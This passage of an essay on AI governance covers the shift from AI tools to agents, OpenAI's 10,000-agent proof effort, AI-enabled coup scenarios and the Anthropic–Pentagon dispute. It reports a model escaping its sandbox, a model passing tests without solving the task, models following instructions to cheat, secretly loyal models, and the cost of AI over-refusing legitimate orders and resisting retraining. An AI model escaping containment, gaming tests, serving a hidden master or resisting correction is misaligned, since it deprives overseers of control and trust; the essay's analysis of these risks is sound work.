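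Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares the market to natural selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Companies copy the AIs that do well and abandon the others. If AIs that need less supervision and gain more influence do better, those traits will spread whether or not developers want them to.

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, described how a tool could become an agent without competition. If someone asks a tool for the plan that best achieves a goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent and let it pursue that goal. The tool doesn't have to deceive the user, who only has to follow its advice.

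Hendrycks's argument is the hardest of the three to answer with a better design, because a safe design that loses customers leaves the market. Armstrong's is easier to answer because a company could refuse to connect its tool to anything, though it might give in once a rival connected its own.

### What OpenAI built

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". The description was fair because the product mostly answered one message at a time. In January 2025 the company released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the customer. Agents for research and programming followed within months.

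In September 2026, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that its first goal was to navigate the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher. It also wanted to find ways for people to remain part of the process by which AI improves itself, which it seems to regard as an unsolved problem.

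OpenAI's description of its purpose has changed less than its products. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still compared AI to steam engines and electricity, which give people more capability. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki also denied wanting to automate everything. OpenAI can hold both positions and still sell agents, as long as customers decide what the agents are for.

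Branwen predicted the move from tools to agents much better than Drexler did. Companies offered agents even though customers could have had advice alone. Drexler deserves some credit because he always allowed for agents as products, and an agent that books a trip and then stops has a bounded goal. The reviewer's warning sign was a switch to broad goals. Fixing a program or booking a trip isn't a broad goal, but an automated AI researcher would come much closer to having one.

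It is less clear that competition caused developers to turn tools into agents. A company with no rivals might also have sold agents, because customers like having work done for them. If demand is the main reason, slowing the race between developers would delay agents but not prevent them.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents worked on it under the direction of the company's mathematicians. The agents spent 88 hours on the problem and then 17 hours on formal verification, according to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026).

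That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Suppose each agent had stopped once an hour for a person to approve its next step. If each approval took one minute, OpenAI would have needed about 167 people reviewing around the clock. If a reviewer needed a full hour to understand what the agent was doing, it would have needed 10,000. One-minute approvals would be expensive but possible, though a minute is hardly enough to check research mathematics. This is the bottleneck Branwen described, on a larger scale than any example he had available.

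Yet people kept control of the two points that matter most in Drexler's model. They chose the problem, and they could check the answer without trusting the agents. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still had to make sure that the formal statement matched the original question, but that is much less work than following the whole proof. Yudkowsky's worry about displayed answers mostly does not apply here, because a persuasive explanation cannot make Lean accept a false step.

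Few other kinds of work have such a checker. Programmers can run tests, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests without solving the problem. A medical trial can show whether a drug works, but it takes several years. A company that follows an AI's strategy may never find out whether the strategy was good or the company was lucky. Human judges aren't very reliable checkers either. Branwen notes that the people who rated answers for OpenAI's training easily fell for fluently written mistakes.

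Relying on tasks that computers can check creates a further problem. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried that AI would be better at measurable aims such as clicks or profit than at vague ones such as giving users something of real value. Some crimes are also easy to measure, since a thief can tell whether the money arrived and a hacker whether the password worked. Agents could therefore become very good at such crimes while people still struggle to check whether an AI's advice on schools is any good.

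Lean also checks only the proof, so it can't show whether any of the 10,000 agents did something they shouldn't have while working on it. Companies that let agents work unsupervised need separate evidence of how the agents behaved, and OpenAI had already had trouble with this that summer.

### Whether one developer can hold back

In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic saw no need to pause. Safety monitoring, which is part of OpenAI's response, adds about 20% to the compute it uses, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). With that overhead, the same chips do about a sixth less useful work.

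Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Meanwhile, the company was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan because it couldn't keep up with demand for its Astra model. A company with that much demand gives up a lot of money if it trains and releases models more slowly.

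On November 30, OpenAI then published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits, like those Pachocki had proposed, would depend on safeguards and could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

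The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while without a law or an agreement, but not that it could accept a permanent disadvantage. OpenAI's proposal suggests that it doesn't want to accept one. Its account of that disadvantage isn't neutral evidence, since a leading company may benefit from rules that keep its rivals from overtaking it. Still, OpenAI gave something up by publishing its prediction scores. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's scores in return.

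Sharing figures is a much smaller commitment than stopping. The proposed limits also wouldn't keep AI a tool, because they restrict capability, and a model below the threshold could still act alone for days. Ivanov estimates that thresholds based only on skill at predicting text could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming the results for open models apply more widely. Aguirre's legal limits would at least bind every company at once. OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't.

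## Whether obedient AI concentrates power in those who command it

Capability limits like those OpenAI proposes would still leave somebody in command of the AI they permit. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, officials to sign arrest warrants and workers to keep the power stations running. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do all of these jobs while obeying one person, so a plotter would no longer need other people's cooperation.

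### How AI could help with a coup

An AI workforce has *singular loyalty* if it openly obeys one leader or a small group. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. Even if nobody is planning a coup at that point, the robots will carry out some illegal orders if a later leader gives them.

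A *secret loyalty* is harder to notice. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the army would buy one of the later models. To the army, the secret loyalty would look like misalignment, but it would be misuse because the chief executive intended it.

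Forethought's other risk factor is *exclusive access*. A few people might have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and they could use it even if no government or army had automated anything. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may keep the most dangerous ones from the public for good safety reasons. Anthropic was cautious in this way with its Mythos model in April 2026. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and announced a project to deploy it for defensive cybersecurity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. This was probably sensible, but it gave a few organisations a capability that others lacked.

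Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that the project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, that each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person because it never stops, and that a copy needs no more computation than a human brain. If a copy needed a hundred times as much, the same chips would supply 50 to 500 million workers, which is far more than any army has, and some past coups needed only a few battalions. So the estimate could be badly wrong without much affecting the argument, as long as AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. Forethought acknowledged that the AI of April 2025 was far from able to do that work.

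### Which limits would help

Whether a limit on AI prevents a coup depends on what it restricts.

| Kind of AI | Loyal to one leader | Secretly loyal | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only advises | People still have to act | Could slant its advice | Remains |
| Has no goals of its own | Remains if someone connects its answers to machines | Harder, since loyalty is a kind of goal | Remains |
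| Does bounded tasks | Remains if the task is using force | Remains within each task | Remains if one person commands enough services |
| Lacks Aguirre's three-way combination | Narrow weapons remain, but not general replacements for people | The same | Remains for expert advice |
| Simply obeys | Remains | Remains, with a hidden commander | Remains |

Aguirre's limits work well against the first two dangers, because an AI that could fully replace a soldier or an official would be AGI. However, a drone that guards a bridge and shoots at anyone who approaches needs autonomy and skill but hardly any generality. Under Aguirre's tiers, a developer could build it after registration and sell it with an approved safety case and audits. A few thousand such drones might do the work of the few battalions. Preventing this takes a separate rule about weapons, such as Forethought's recommendation that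 no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Exclusive access is much harder to prevent by limiting what AI does. A president with sole access to the world's best AI legal and political adviser could find the weak points in a constitution, learn which judges to replace first and write a different message to every voter. None of this requires the AI to act. The president would still need people to carry out the plan, and they could refuse, but the plan would be better and the opposition would have no comparable adviser.

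So limits that keep people in the important jobs should produce joint reduction, while limits that leave a small group with superior advice produce residue. Transfer comes mainly from making AI more obedient. Forethought points out that a general is unlikely to plan a coup around robots that are obviously misaligned. A legal limit could also cause transfer indirectly if it left the best permitted tools with a handful of organisations, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

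People could lose power without any coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens, and people may lose influence even if every system does what its operator wants. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" of some oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one that lives on revenue from AI might behave the same way. This outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Limits on what AI may do would help only if they kept human work valuable, and an AI that only advises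 could still make most advisers redundant.

### Whether AI refuses bad orders

If AI replaces people who can refuse orders, developers could try to make it refuse too. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025), which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, only about 12% to 16% were honest.

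In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. The human agents followed fewer than half of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, whereas the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed most of them. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced it but usually didn't eliminate it.

Misreporting a die roll for a few pennies is far less serious than helping with a coup, and a model that does the first might still refuse to plan mass arrests. Developers have also since replaced all of these models. For rulers, the result about goals seems more worrying to me than the one about obedience, because a ruler who tells an AI to "make sure we win" could get fraud without ordering it.

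Developers' written rules for their models differ on how much a model should judge for itself. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts and voters, and acts openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, observes that people normally reserve such conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

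OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a list of forbidden uses, including persecution and mass surveillance. It also commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes for the August 2026 version, but these mostly concern other things, such as how models should treat teenagers.

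OpenAI's approach makes it easier to predict what the model should refuse, but Anthropic's covers more cases. For example, a president who quietly replaces the heads of independent agencies with loyalists may not be doing anything on a list of prohibited acts, but might fail a test of fair process and accountability. Both documents describe intended behaviour, which models don't always follow. Anthropic also notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Governments are likely customers for such models, so this exception could matter most where a coup is possible.

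### The price of an AI that judges its orders

An AI that decides which orders are legitimate is less of a tool. It needs values of its own and enough knowledge of politics to apply them, and it may be wrong. Suppose a government's AI receives ten million orders a day, of which ten are illegitimate. If it wrongly refuses one legitimate order in a thousand, it will block about 10,000 legitimate orders a day while stopping at most ten illegitimate ones. Officials would soon ask for a version that refuses fewer orders.

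Human soldiers also differ in which orders they would refuse, while copies of one AI model will tend to judge an order the same way. A plotter who finds a justification that persuades one copy can therefore probably persuade a whole army of them. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write such justifications. It recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, which would make it harder to persuade every system with the same argument.

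Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly, like a conscientious objector, and not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. Whoever controls the training can therefore retrain it to stop refusing. An AI that resisted retraining would keep its good judgement, but if its judgement were bad, people would have no way to correct it. A better-written constitution doesn't remove this tradeoff, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe for corrigibility.

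Refusal can still be useful even if it only causes delay. Retraining a model to comply takes time and, for now, requires engineers, who may object or talk to a journalist. That protection weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government punished a company for refusing some military uses of its AI. According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

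Anthropic was worried about malfunction in autonomous weapons and misuse in surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. A promise to stay within the law doesn't resolve the worry about surveillance, because the misuse might be legal.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced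 the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. But one company's refusal doesn't deprive a government of AI if a competitor will supply it, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

In this dispute, the refusal came from Anthropic, not Claude, and the restrictions were terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, only the model could have refused. The clearest example of a model's refusal in the court's account comes from a separate case in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic treated this as a problem and worked with the government to fix it.

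On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case about a different supply-chain law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the label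 "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The Pentagon can test a model before using it, and the California court noted that a delivered model doesn't change. But Katsas pointed out at the hearing that the military will soon need newer models, and the supplier decides how to train those. On this reasoning, a developer that trains a model to refuse some government orders could give the government grounds to exclude it. The ruling doesn't forbid such training, but it makes it commercially risky for developers that want to sell to the Pentagon, the customer with the most soldiers AI could replace.

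The government's supporters also have a serious argument. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* repeats the think tank's argument to the appeals court that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and Forethought itself counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup. Training a model to refuse orders takes power from the person giving them and gives some of it to whoever wrote the rules.

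Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a win for Anthropic would settle only how the government may treat a supplier, and the Pentagon could still use another company's AI for surveillance wherever the law allows it. Congress could change that by banning such surveillance, which would then fall outside "all lawful uses".
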